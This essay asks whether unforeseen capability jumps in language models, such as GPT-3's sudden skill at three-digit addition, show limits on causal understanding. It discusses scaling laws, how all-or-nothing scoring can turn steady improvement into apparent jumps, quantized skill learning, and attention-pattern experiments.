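# Whether unforeseeable capability jumps in AI are consistent with limits on causal understanding

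## What is meant by a jump, a forecast and an explanation

A capability jump is a large rise in what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do between one model and a somewhat larger or better trained one. The best-known cases come from language models, the programs behind chatbots, and some of these jumps surprised the people who built the models. Such surprises seem relevant to an older philosophical disagreement about how far causes are intelligible, that is, how far knowing a cause lets one see why its effect follows, and not only that it does. The developers chose the causes themselves, namely the network, the data and the training procedure, but still did not foresee the effect.

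An unforeseen jump in capability may reveal a lot or very little about the limits of causal understanding, depending on why the forecast failed. Failing to forecast a jump is different from lacking an explanation for it, but people can easily infer the second from the first without noticing.

### Training, scale and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A neural network computes these probabilities. It consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. These numbers, and a few others like them, are the model's parameters, and large models have billions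 of them.

The parameters start out random. During training, an algorithm runs the network over enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts them to make the actual next tokens more probable. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that programmers specify how the network learns from data but not how it will produce any given result. No line of code contains a rule for addition, so developers find out whether a model can add by testing it.

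The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this first and most expensive stage, pre-training, from post-training, in which developers refine the model with chosen examples and rewards. The addition example below comes from a model that had only been pre-trained.

Scale means the size of a model, the amount of its training data and the amount of computation used to train it. The three usually grow together, so "a larger model" tends to mean more of all three. Researchers measure computation in arithmetic operations. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model and the source of much of the early evidence, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025, more than three hundred times as many.

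Training pushes down a quantity known as the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came first, and so on. A model that was certain of the right token adds nothing to the sum. One that gave it a probability of 50% adds 0.69, and one that gave it 1% adds 4.6. (Some papers report the same quantity as "log-perplexity".)

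A score on a task measures one skill, for example by the share of addition problems or exam questions a model gets right. The loss is an average over all the text, and a single skill may be involved in only a tiny fraction of it, so a fall in the loss alone may not show which skills have improved.

### The jump in three-digit addition

By 2022 researchers knew that loss falls very regularly with scale. They describe this with a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of scale. Its simplest form is L = a × C^(−b), where C is the amount of computation used and a and b are constants estimated from smaller models. Each tenfold increase in computation then multiplies the loss by the same factor. If b is 0.05, for illustration, that factor is about 0.89, so ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Loss cannot keep falling forever, because text has some unpredictability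 that no model can remove, but the fit held over several orders of magnitude. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, observes that the fit was good enough to remove much of the risk of investing in bigger models.

Particular abilities, puzzlingly, did not behave like this. The first example was three-digit addition, which OpenAI had tested across the GPT-3 family with questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?". Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the answers right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

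*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports evidence that the largest model had not simply memorised more sums. A search of the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems found only 17 of them, or 0.8%. The model's wrong answers also often contained slips such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was working the sums out. The gap in model sizes seems a more serious reason for caution. The GPT-3 family had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, so the steep part of the curve is a line drawn between two points. The rise may have been abrupt within that gap or fairly steady across it.

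DeepMind's Gopher model also showed a jump, on a broad test of knowledge where guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full version, with 280 billion, reached 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared the contrast between such jumps and a smooth loss curve to weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than on average over a season, because a single data point can vary far more than a broad average. The analogy shows that the two findings are compatible, but it doesn't explain why addition appeared at the scale it did. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was not clear when or why such jumps happen.

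Later the same year Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon the name and the definition that stuck. An ability is emergent, on their account, if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and for that reason nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. They listed more than twenty cases. According to *Emergence* (2025), which follows the concept from physics to computer science, the paper had gathered more than 5,500 citations within four years. (Philosophers had long used the word for other things, among them properties of a whole that nobody could deduce even from complete knowledge of its parts.)

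As CSET points out, the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues plainly meant to include both. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, treats both as part of the idea. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces the topic with the one-sentence definition and adds that the suddenness is disputed, because some jumps disappear under a finer-grained score.

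Small models can now add well. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four openly available language models on simple addition, three of them with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none scored below 98.5%. Networks built only for addition can be far smaller. Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest network of the type used in language models that can learn to add ten-digit numbers. The leading entry has 62 parameters and makes no errors on the test. It can do nothing else, so comparing it with GPT-3 is unfair, but it shows that addition itself does not require a hundred billion parameters. Wei and colleagues had already written in 2022 that the scale at which an ability appears depends on the data and the training, and is not a fixed property of the ability.

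### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, ask what "cannot be predicted" is supposed to mean in such definitions. It is a fair question, because someone who says that a jump came out of nowhere may be making any of four claims:

- The jump was unforeseen: nobody in fact predicted it.
- The jump was unforeseeable: nobody could have predicted it from what was available beforehand.
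- The jump is unexplained: nobody has yet given a good account of why it happened.
- The jump is inexplicable: no such account exists for anyone to find.

Whether a jump was unforeseen can be checked against forecasts made beforehand. CSET describes contests in which researchers predicted the test scores of future language models. The Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran them, with money at stake. The forecasts made in 2021 for the following year were far too low on some tasks, while those made in 2022 for 2023 came much closer. So the same kind of progress can be unforeseen one year and foreseen fairly well the next, without any change in how intelligible the models are.

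A forecast can also fail because it rests on a wrong explanation of why a model lacks an ability. When given only one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's basic design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google later trained PaLM, a model with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance, so a different design wasn't needed to do so.

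Calling a jump unforeseeable is a much stronger claim, and it is incomplete until one specifies who is forecasting and with what theory. Wei and colleagues in effect specify both, since their forecaster takes the task scores of smaller models and extends them in a straight line. If those scores are flat at chance level, the forecast will be flat too, so the jump is unforeseeable by that method almost by definition. A forecaster with a better method might still foresee it. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues sets a stricter standard, defining emergent capabilities as "hard to predict, even with full information about the training setup". Even this definition doesn't make prediction impossible, and the same volume reports that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps really are. Someone with full information about the setup and enough computers could also run the training and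 look at the result, though that would hardly count as forecasting.

A forecaster may also need information from outside the model. Bengio and colleagues mention that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A forecaster who knew everything about the trained network but had never thought of that prompt would have predicted too low a score.

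Whether a jump is unexplained depends on what is known at the time. In 2022, Wei and colleagues wrote that there were few compelling explanations for why abilities emerge as they do, and offered some tentative ones. For instance, if a problem takes a certain number of steps in sequence, a network may need at least a proportional number of layers to solve it, and a shallower one would fail however well it had learned each step. If this turned out to be right for a given task, it would be an ordinary explanation of the threshold.

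The fourth claim, that a jump is inexplicable, differs in kind from the others because no number of failed attempts to explain the jump can establish it. It requires an argument that no attempt could succeed. CSET calls the surprises "neither magical nor inexplicable" and attributes them to a limited ability to predict. It mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it, but the burden of proof surely lies with whoever says that an explanation is impossible.

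To conclude that a jump was unforeseeable because nobody foresaw it, one must assume that the forecasters had already used the best methods available to anyone. Concluding that it is also inexplicable requires a second assumption, that whatever can be explained afterwards could have been predicted beforehand. This second assumption is false, although it sounds reasonable.

### Prediction without understanding, and the reverse

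Astronomers can both forecast and explain eclipses. They can give the time of an eclipse centuries ahead, and they can explain that it happens because the Moon passes between the Earth and the Sun, or the Earth's shadow falls on the Moon, at a time determined by gravity and motion. But Babylonian astronomers could forecast eclipses without a theory of gravity. They knew that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, a little over eighteen years, and could use this cycle to say when one was likely.

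The fall of loss with scale resembles the Babylonian stage. Researchers fitted a curve to the losses of small models and found that it roughly predicted the losses of large ones, before there was any agreed theory of why the curve had that shape. Anyone who trusted the formula could forecast the loss of a model that did not yet exist, but could only have pointed to earlier data points to explain why loss falls as a power of the computation.

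A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, shows the opposite: we can explain a motion that nobody could have predicted in detail. Its equations of motion are textbook mechanics. Yet when it swings widely, a minute difference in the starting position grows until two releases that looked identical end in quite different motions. Suppose an error grows tenfold every second. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by only three seconds, and extending it by three more requires another thousandfold improvement. Detailed prediction soon becomes hopeless, though we still understand why the pendulum moves as it does and why the forecast fails.

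The last case may be imaginary. Suppose two substances that have never been in contact produce a blue flash when they touch, and that this follows from no deeper law about their parts. The law that they flash is then brute, meaning that it has no further explanation, even in principle. No one could have foreseen the first flash. After ten flashes, anyone could predict the next one, but no one would understand it any better. Whether nature contains brute laws is disputed. On the Humean view, causation is regular succession with no connection that reason could grasp, so all the basic laws are somewhat brute.

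A surprising jump might resemble the pendulum, the blue flash, or an eclipse seen by someone who has not yet learned astronomy. The surprise is the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from surprise alone which one a jump resembles.

### Consistency and evidence

The claim that capability jumps are consistent with limits on causal intelligibility is weak, because it means only that both could exist in the same world. A cough is consistent with a broken toe, since a person can have both, but one is no reason to suspect the other. Refuting the claim would require showing that one rules out the other.

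The claim that jumps are evidence for such limits is stronger. Write J for the fact that unforeseen jumps occur and L for the thesis that causal intelligibility is limited. J is evidence for L only if

P(J | L) > P(J | not L),

in words, if unforeseen jumps are more probable in a world with such limits than in a world without them. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. At a ratio of one, J gives no reason to believe L.

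To establish the first claim, we need only find one coherent way for J and L to be true together. To assess the second, we must estimate how many surprises would occur even if every effect were intelligible to someone with the right theory, but researchers lacked that theory, used coarse scores or had no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. It also matters whose limits L describes, because a limit on what AI researchers could understand in 2022 is much narrower than a limit on what any reasoner could ever understand, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other.

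## How scoring can turn steady improvement into a jump

Some jumps in task scores would have appeared even if the models had improved steadily, because of how researchers marked the answers. An addition test usually gives one point for an exactly correct answer and none for any other. Under this exact-match scoring, a model that gets nine out of ten digits right scores the same as one that writes nonsense.

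### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing marking

Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each of them right with probability p. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one token makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p multiplied by itself L times:

exact-match score ≈ p^L.

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

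| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first two rows, the model's errors per answer fall from five to two, but its exact-match score barely rises. Between the second row and the last, errors fall by less than two and the score climbs by 79 percentage points, even though nothing special happens inside the model at 0.8.

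Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built on this formula to argue that many reported emergent abilities come from the researchers' choice of score. They connect it to scaling laws by writing p as e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss per token on the answers, so the exact-match score is about e^(−Lℓ). If ℓ starts at 0.69 (p = 0.5) and halves with every tenfold increase in scale, the scores on ten-token answers are 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42%, 65% and 81%. This curve is steep, but the rise takes several orders of magnitude. It looks like a sudden jump when the lowest scores show up as zero and few models lie on the steep part.

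Multiple-choice answers often need only one token, so the power formula doesn't apply to them, but a cut-off can have a similar effect. The model earns a point if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. On a question with two options, it earns the whole point when the correct option's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, and nothing more if that probability then rises to 0.99. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jumps get higher gradually while the chance of clearing it rises quickly. But on a test with many questions, the average rises sharply only if models cross the cut-off on many of them at about the same scale.

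Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, proved the general point that a score with a threshold can jump while the model's underlying confidence changes gradually. They also worked out where the jump falls. If the model's confidence at scale λ is within a/λ^α of certainty, where a and α are constants, it has passed a threshold τ by the scale

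λ = (a / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

Requiring k separate parts of an answer to be right at once multiplies the scale at which the ability seems to arrive by k^(1/α). With four parts and α = 0.5, that scale is 16 times larger, although only the marking scheme has changed. In a test of a panel of contemporary models on a task with several parts, the exact score stayed near zero until a single system crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly.

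### When errors are not independent

Real errors are not independent, so the exact probability of a correct answer can be far from p^L. That probability is the chance that the first token is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first is, and so on. If answers have ten tokens, each right 90% of the time, independent errors give an exact-match score of 35%. If the errors instead all fall in the same answers, so that one answer in ten is wrong throughout, the score is 90%, the same as the per-token accuracy, and the scoring does not make improvement look steeper. If every answer contains exactly one error, the score is zero.

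There is a concrete reason to expect correlated errors. Language models process every token with the same fixed parameters, so small inaccuracies can add up instead of cancelling out, as *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) argues. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attacks a different assumption, that all tokens are equally hard. At a uniform error rate of 1%, a text of 100 tokens would be free of errors 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens almost never, yet models write coherent texts of several pages. Its alternative separates k key tokens, on which the rest of the text depends, from the other n − k:

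P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. If the second rate is close to zero, what matters is the number of key tokens, which grows more slowly than the text. A long answer with few difficult points should therefore produce a gentler rise than its length suggests.

So p^L gives the general shape of the curve but shouldn't be trusted for exact values. Schaeffer and colleagues concede this, calling one step in their derivation "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry", but they find that the results resemble the published jumps.

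### Tests too small to register success

A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. If its accuracy rose more than tenfold, to 1.3%, it would still average only about one correct answer, which would look like luck. A researcher would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer at the original rate.

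Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a problem of resolution, because a test of N questions can't distinguish success rates much closer together than 1/N. The flat part of a chart then looks like complete inability, though models may be improving considerably across it. The problem is severe for exact-match scores because small models' progress raises them by only tiny amounts, which a short test can't detect.

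### Marking the same answers differently

If the scoring method produces the jumps, changing it should remove them even if the models stay the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After two worked examples, the models had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers.

Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as models grew. The same answers showed smooth improvement with scale when scored by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. Answer length also affected both scores roughly as predicted. Each extra digit reduced the exact-match score by a similar factor, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

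They then generated more questions, and every model scored above chance even on exact match, including small ones that had seemed unable to do the tasks. This is perhaps the strongest evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone draws a curve. The smoothness under edit distance is weaker evidence, since it is based on four models with a 26-fold gap between the two largest.

Schaeffer and colleagues could not run such tests on other developers' models, so they turned to published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They computed an "emergence score" for each combination of task, metric and model family by dividing the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of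 the claimed cases. One was exact match, and the other gave a point when the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option.

BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and the jumps mostly did not appear under metrics other than those two. This partly answers the objection that the 92% is high just because most tasks use them. Some jumps may also be due to chance, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations in which to look for a sharp rise.

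Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. In autoencoders, which compress a picture and then reconstruct it, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" to reconstruct pictures suddenly appeared. The steady improvement of a network that classified handwritten characters also became a jump when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a short series correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it created the published ones. The researchers explicitly leave open the possibility that language models have genuinely emergent abilities.

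### Thresholds that survive a finer score

The best evidence that some do comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted their task scores against loss instead of size. Models with equal loss did about equally well, even when their sizes differed.

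On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Those four were one set of exam questions and one set of math word problems in each of English and Chinese. Poor resolution can't explain the English exam result, because that test has 14,042 questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25% with a standard error of less than 0.4 points.

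Du and colleagues then scored both sets of exam questions with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. But the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, improved before the threshold. This early improvement seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, who had used the Brier score to remove jumps from the results of LaMDA, a family of Google models.

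But the Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. If the correct answer is equally often A, B, C or D, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the second has half the score because it is less overconfident. Only a score below 0.75 shows some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the models in this experiment achieved that only after passing the loss threshold. Du and colleagues suspect the same problem in the LaMDA results, where by their estimate only the largest model beat guessing. This is less certain because they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the score.

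A smooth curve can therefore also mislead, if it measures something other than the ability in question. Still, Du and colleagues found that performance rises gradually after the threshold instead of jumping. They checked continuous measures only on the exam questions, so exact-match marking may have contributed to the threshold in the word problems. The figure of 2.2 has no general significance, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens.

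Other evidence is also mixed. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei shows that the loss itself has a large kink on a task of converting text into phonetic symbols. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing metrics but reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and cites abrupt changes within single training runs.

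### Which score matters, and to whom

Wei also questions whether a smoother score measures what matters. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use. Any scheme of partial credit is also somewhat arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* defends partial credit on the grounds that 376 seems a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. It is better, but if each digit is a token, edit distance scores 376 and 978 equally because each has one wrong digit, even though 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600.

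For long tasks, the all-or-nothing result can matter even more. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy that is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 690. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes this effect as large practical returns from small improvements. It also finds that real models don't keep a constant accuracy per step, and may correct their own mistakes. For a user with a 500-step task, the difference between those two models is real, so "mirage" seems the wrong word for it.

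The smooth measure is more useful to a developer who wants to predict the change, but only if it makes the prediction possible before the large models exist. Wei notes that the original work on emergent abilities had already found loss improving in small models whose task scores were at chance, and that this had not enabled anyone to predict the later rise. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly complained to Quanta Magazine that the mirage argument doesn't show how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities are in that sense "still unpredictable".

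To replace an all-or-nothing score with a gradual one, a researcher has to know the parts of the task. For addition, the digits are an obvious choice. But Windows on Theory points out that we may not know how to break many real tasks into simpler, predictable components, especially before any model can do them. To test the smooth measures fairly, researchers would settle on the metric and the curve before training the larger model, then compare the forecast with the result.

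### Learning from examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to explain away many of the jumps without appealing to metrics. According to Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, they claim that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning is a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Lu and colleagues think that models trained to follow instructions probably use it implicitly, even when the prompt contains no examples. On this view, large models apply a general ability to many tasks rather than acquiring a separate new ability for each.

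Havlík, a philosopher, objects that inputs are integral to how a network operates. Without input, a trained network is only a mass of numbers, and at the level of single units there is no difference between a worked example and the question that follows it. Havlík therefore argues that whatever the network does with either is a product of the whole system, and so emergent. Havlík also finds it unclear what improvement Lu and colleagues would accept as "truly" emergent.

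The argument about single units would also rule out any distinction between chemistry and other subjects. Nothing in a single unit marks a question as being about chemistry, but a model can still be better at chemistry than at French. Researchers can also test whether examples matter by removing them from the prompt. The request for a clear criterion is more reasonable. And if Lu and colleagues are right, in-context learning itself still needs explaining, because the smaller GPT-3 models also received examples of addition and mostly failed. Their proposal would leave fewer jumps to explain, perhaps only one.

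### Suddenness and inexplicability

A gradual cause can have a sudden effect that we can explain, as the table of ten-token answers shows. If a model improves steadily and its answers are marked all-or-nothing, anyone who knows the formula should expect a steep rise in its score, whether or not causal understanding has limits. The suddenness of such a rise is therefore almost no evidence for those limits.

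The formula takes the improvement in p as given, but that improvement can also be surprising. If we treat scores as probabilities of a correct answer, GPT-3's loss on a whole answer fell roughly elevenfold, from about 2.5 to 0.22, when its score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, a thirteenfold increase in computation would lower the overall loss by only about 12%. The comparison is loose because sums are fully predictable, unlike ordinary text. But scoring the answers differently would not explain why the model improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

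## How a network comes to learn an ability abruptly

Networks may learn some skills all at once, which could explain GPT-3's steep improvement at addition. The overall loss would not show these separate jumps because it averages over so many skills. Experiments on small networks, where researchers can watch a skill develop, support at least part of this explanation.

### Many small steps and a smooth curve

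*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes three assumptions. The first is that predicting text requires a great many separate skills, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. The second is that networks learn the most useful skills first. The third is that the frequency with which text requires each skill follows a power law, so a few skills are needed very often and a great many are rarely needed.

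Let p_k be the share of tokens that require the k-th most common skill. The third assumption is then

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / Z,

where α is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to one. For simplicity, suppose that each token requires exactly one skill, and that its loss is b if the network lacks the skill and a smaller value, a, if the network has it. A network with the n most common skills has an average loss of

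L(n) = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + pₙ₊₃ + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of the text that requires a skill the network still lacks. It roughly equals the area under the matching curve, n^(−α) / (αZ), so the avoidable loss, L(n) − a, falls as a power of n, the number of skills learned. If every skill needs about the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to network size, and the loss follows a scaling law. A network can also run short of training examples, so *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats model size and the amount of distinct training text as joint limits on n.

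If α = 1, for example, about 5.8% of the avoidable loss remains after a network learns 10 skills, 0.6% after 100, and 0.06% after 1,000. Learning the hundredth skill removes only about 1% of the remaining avoidable loss, too little to notice on a chart. But it would take the network from failure to success on a test made up entirely of questions that require that skill. This would explain why a model can improve much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

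Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that networks can behave like this. In each of its 500 subtasks, the network had to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100, that is, whether they contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally sooner for more frequent subtasks, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 parity tasks, in which the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on the typical single task. The paper also revises the second assumption, because how soon a network learns a skill depends on the skill's difficulty as well as its frequency.

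Language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. For some tokens, the loss fell at one particular model size. For most, it fell at several sizes, which they attribute to several skills contributing to the same prediction. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain a sharp curve by one skill and a gentle one by many. Michaud and colleagues concede that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

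They also grouped tokens by which parameters matter for predicting them, and checked whether the group sizes followed the expected power law. The measured exponent was −1.24, compared with an expected −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result agrees with the theory but tests it only weakly. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps.

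There is a stronger case that some learning is abrupt than that all of it is. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split a language model's loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found interpretable breakthroughs that did not show in the overall loss curve.

### Abilities that need several skills at once

A network asked to draw a small blue triangle fails unless it gets the size, colour and shape all right. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image-generating networks on simple shapes but included no small blue triangles. By the fourth pass through the training data, the network drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it kept using red, the more common colour. Small blue triangles appeared rather suddenly around the fortieth pass, when the network learned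 to change the colour.

A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose that at every training step a network has probability p of acquiring each sub-skill it lacks, independently of the others, and that it never loses one. The probability that it has all n sub-skills after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.01 this gives:

| Training steps | Chance of having one given sub-skill | Chance of having all ten |
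|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 94% |

In any single run, the network gains the full ability when it learns the last sub-skill. The time this takes grows more slowly than the number of sub-skills. The network needs about 69 steps for an even chance of having learned one sub-skill, 270 for all ten and 495 for all hundred.

The arithmetic is the same as for exact-match marking, with sub-skills in place of tokens. Okawa and colleagues' curve also looks smooth if one averages the scores for size, colour and shape instead of multiplying them. But such jumps are not always an effect of scoring, because sub-skills often don't correspond to separate parts of the answer. If a network has to find the relevant word in a text and then copy it, a failure at the first step leaves nothing in the answer that deserves partial credit.

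How much the last sub-skill matters depends on how the sub-skills combine. Knowing two of three random bits doesn't help in guessing their parity. Minniti and colleagues studied a task where partial knowledge does help. The answer is 0 if two hidden values are both 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that can work out only one of the values is certain of the answer when that value is 0, which is half of the time, and otherwise has to guess. Its loss should therefore level off at half a bit, or 0.35 in the units used for loss above. The loss did pause at about that level, then dropped again when the network learned to work out the second value.

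*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a theoretical estimate of a similar pattern for scale. If a model is reasonably good at individual skills, making it ten times larger should make it about as good at pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase should do the same for groups of four. In tests of real language models, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that composite tasks were learned no earlier than their components in 54 of 76 cases. The exceptions suggest that a network can sometimes solve the whole task without using the expected parts.

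Progress on the parts can also be invisible from outside. The networks in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) gradually built up useful internal features while their answers remained poor, and then suddenly mastered the task. (This differs from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new ones.)

### Attention patterns and the patching experiment

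*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) identified a change inside language models that coincides with the arrival of several abilities. Most language models are transformers, networks that contain many attention heads. For each token, a head distributes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and passes on information from each in proportion to its weight. The weights for a whole text make up the head's attention pattern, which is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

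The researchers used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size they had ten training runs that differed only in their seed, the random starting point. They also had copies of every model from throughout its training, at intervals of 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000 steps. They tested four abilities with one prompt each:

- Copying: the prompt contains a string and then repeats it without its last token, which the model has to supply.
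- In-context repetition: the model has to complete "atten-" with "tion", as an earlier passage in the prompt did. (Heads that do this kind of completion are called induction heads.)
- Pattern completion: the model has to continue a numbered list.
- Indirect object identification: in a sentence about John and Mary, the model has to work out that the missing name is Mary.

Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token more probability than any other. Because this cut-off could make a gradual change look like a jump, they also tracked the probability of the correct token. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually within less than 1% of the training. The change may have been gradual within that interval, but it was abrupt compared with the rest of the run.

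All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned to copy, as did all ten at 410 million. At smaller sizes, only some runs learned it, even though they had the same design and the same collection of training text. Successful runs learned it at widely varying points in training, on average earlier in larger models. The other three tasks showed the same general trends.

To test whether the attention patterns produced the abilities or only appeared at the same time, the researchers took two saved copies of each model, the last without the ability and the first with it, and gave both the same prompt. In the earlier copy, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later copy and left all the parameters unchanged. They did this for each head in turn, picked the 16 heads whose replacement patterns most raised the probability of the correct token, and then replaced all 16 patterns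 together. This recovered most of the difference between the two copies, so the ability appeared earlier than it would have naturally. Replacing fewer patterns had a weaker effect.

Some of the patterns are easy to interpret. In the copying task, two heads went from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it, one on the preceding token and the other on the token to be copied. In the sentence about John and Mary, a head that had put much of its weight on John moved most of it to Mary.

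The experiment is good evidence that the rest of the network was nearly ready, because the earlier copy could use the right patterns as soon as it received them. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used for the test. The earlier copy was also the last one saved before the ability appeared, and patching a much earlier copy might achieve much less.

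It is also unclear how far each ability is a single unit. In the 410-million-parameter model, the sets of 16 heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Copying also appeared at different times for different prompts. Baherwani and colleagues take their results to support the quantization model, but if copying were an indivisible skill, it should presumably appear for all the prompts at once.

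To find out what makes attention patterns hard to learn, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial tasks whose correct patterns they knew. In one task, the network received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the first 16. The loss fell in sudden drops, one each time the network learned to produce another output bit. When each output depended on eight bits instead of three, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. But when they biased the attention weights towards the correct bits, the network learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

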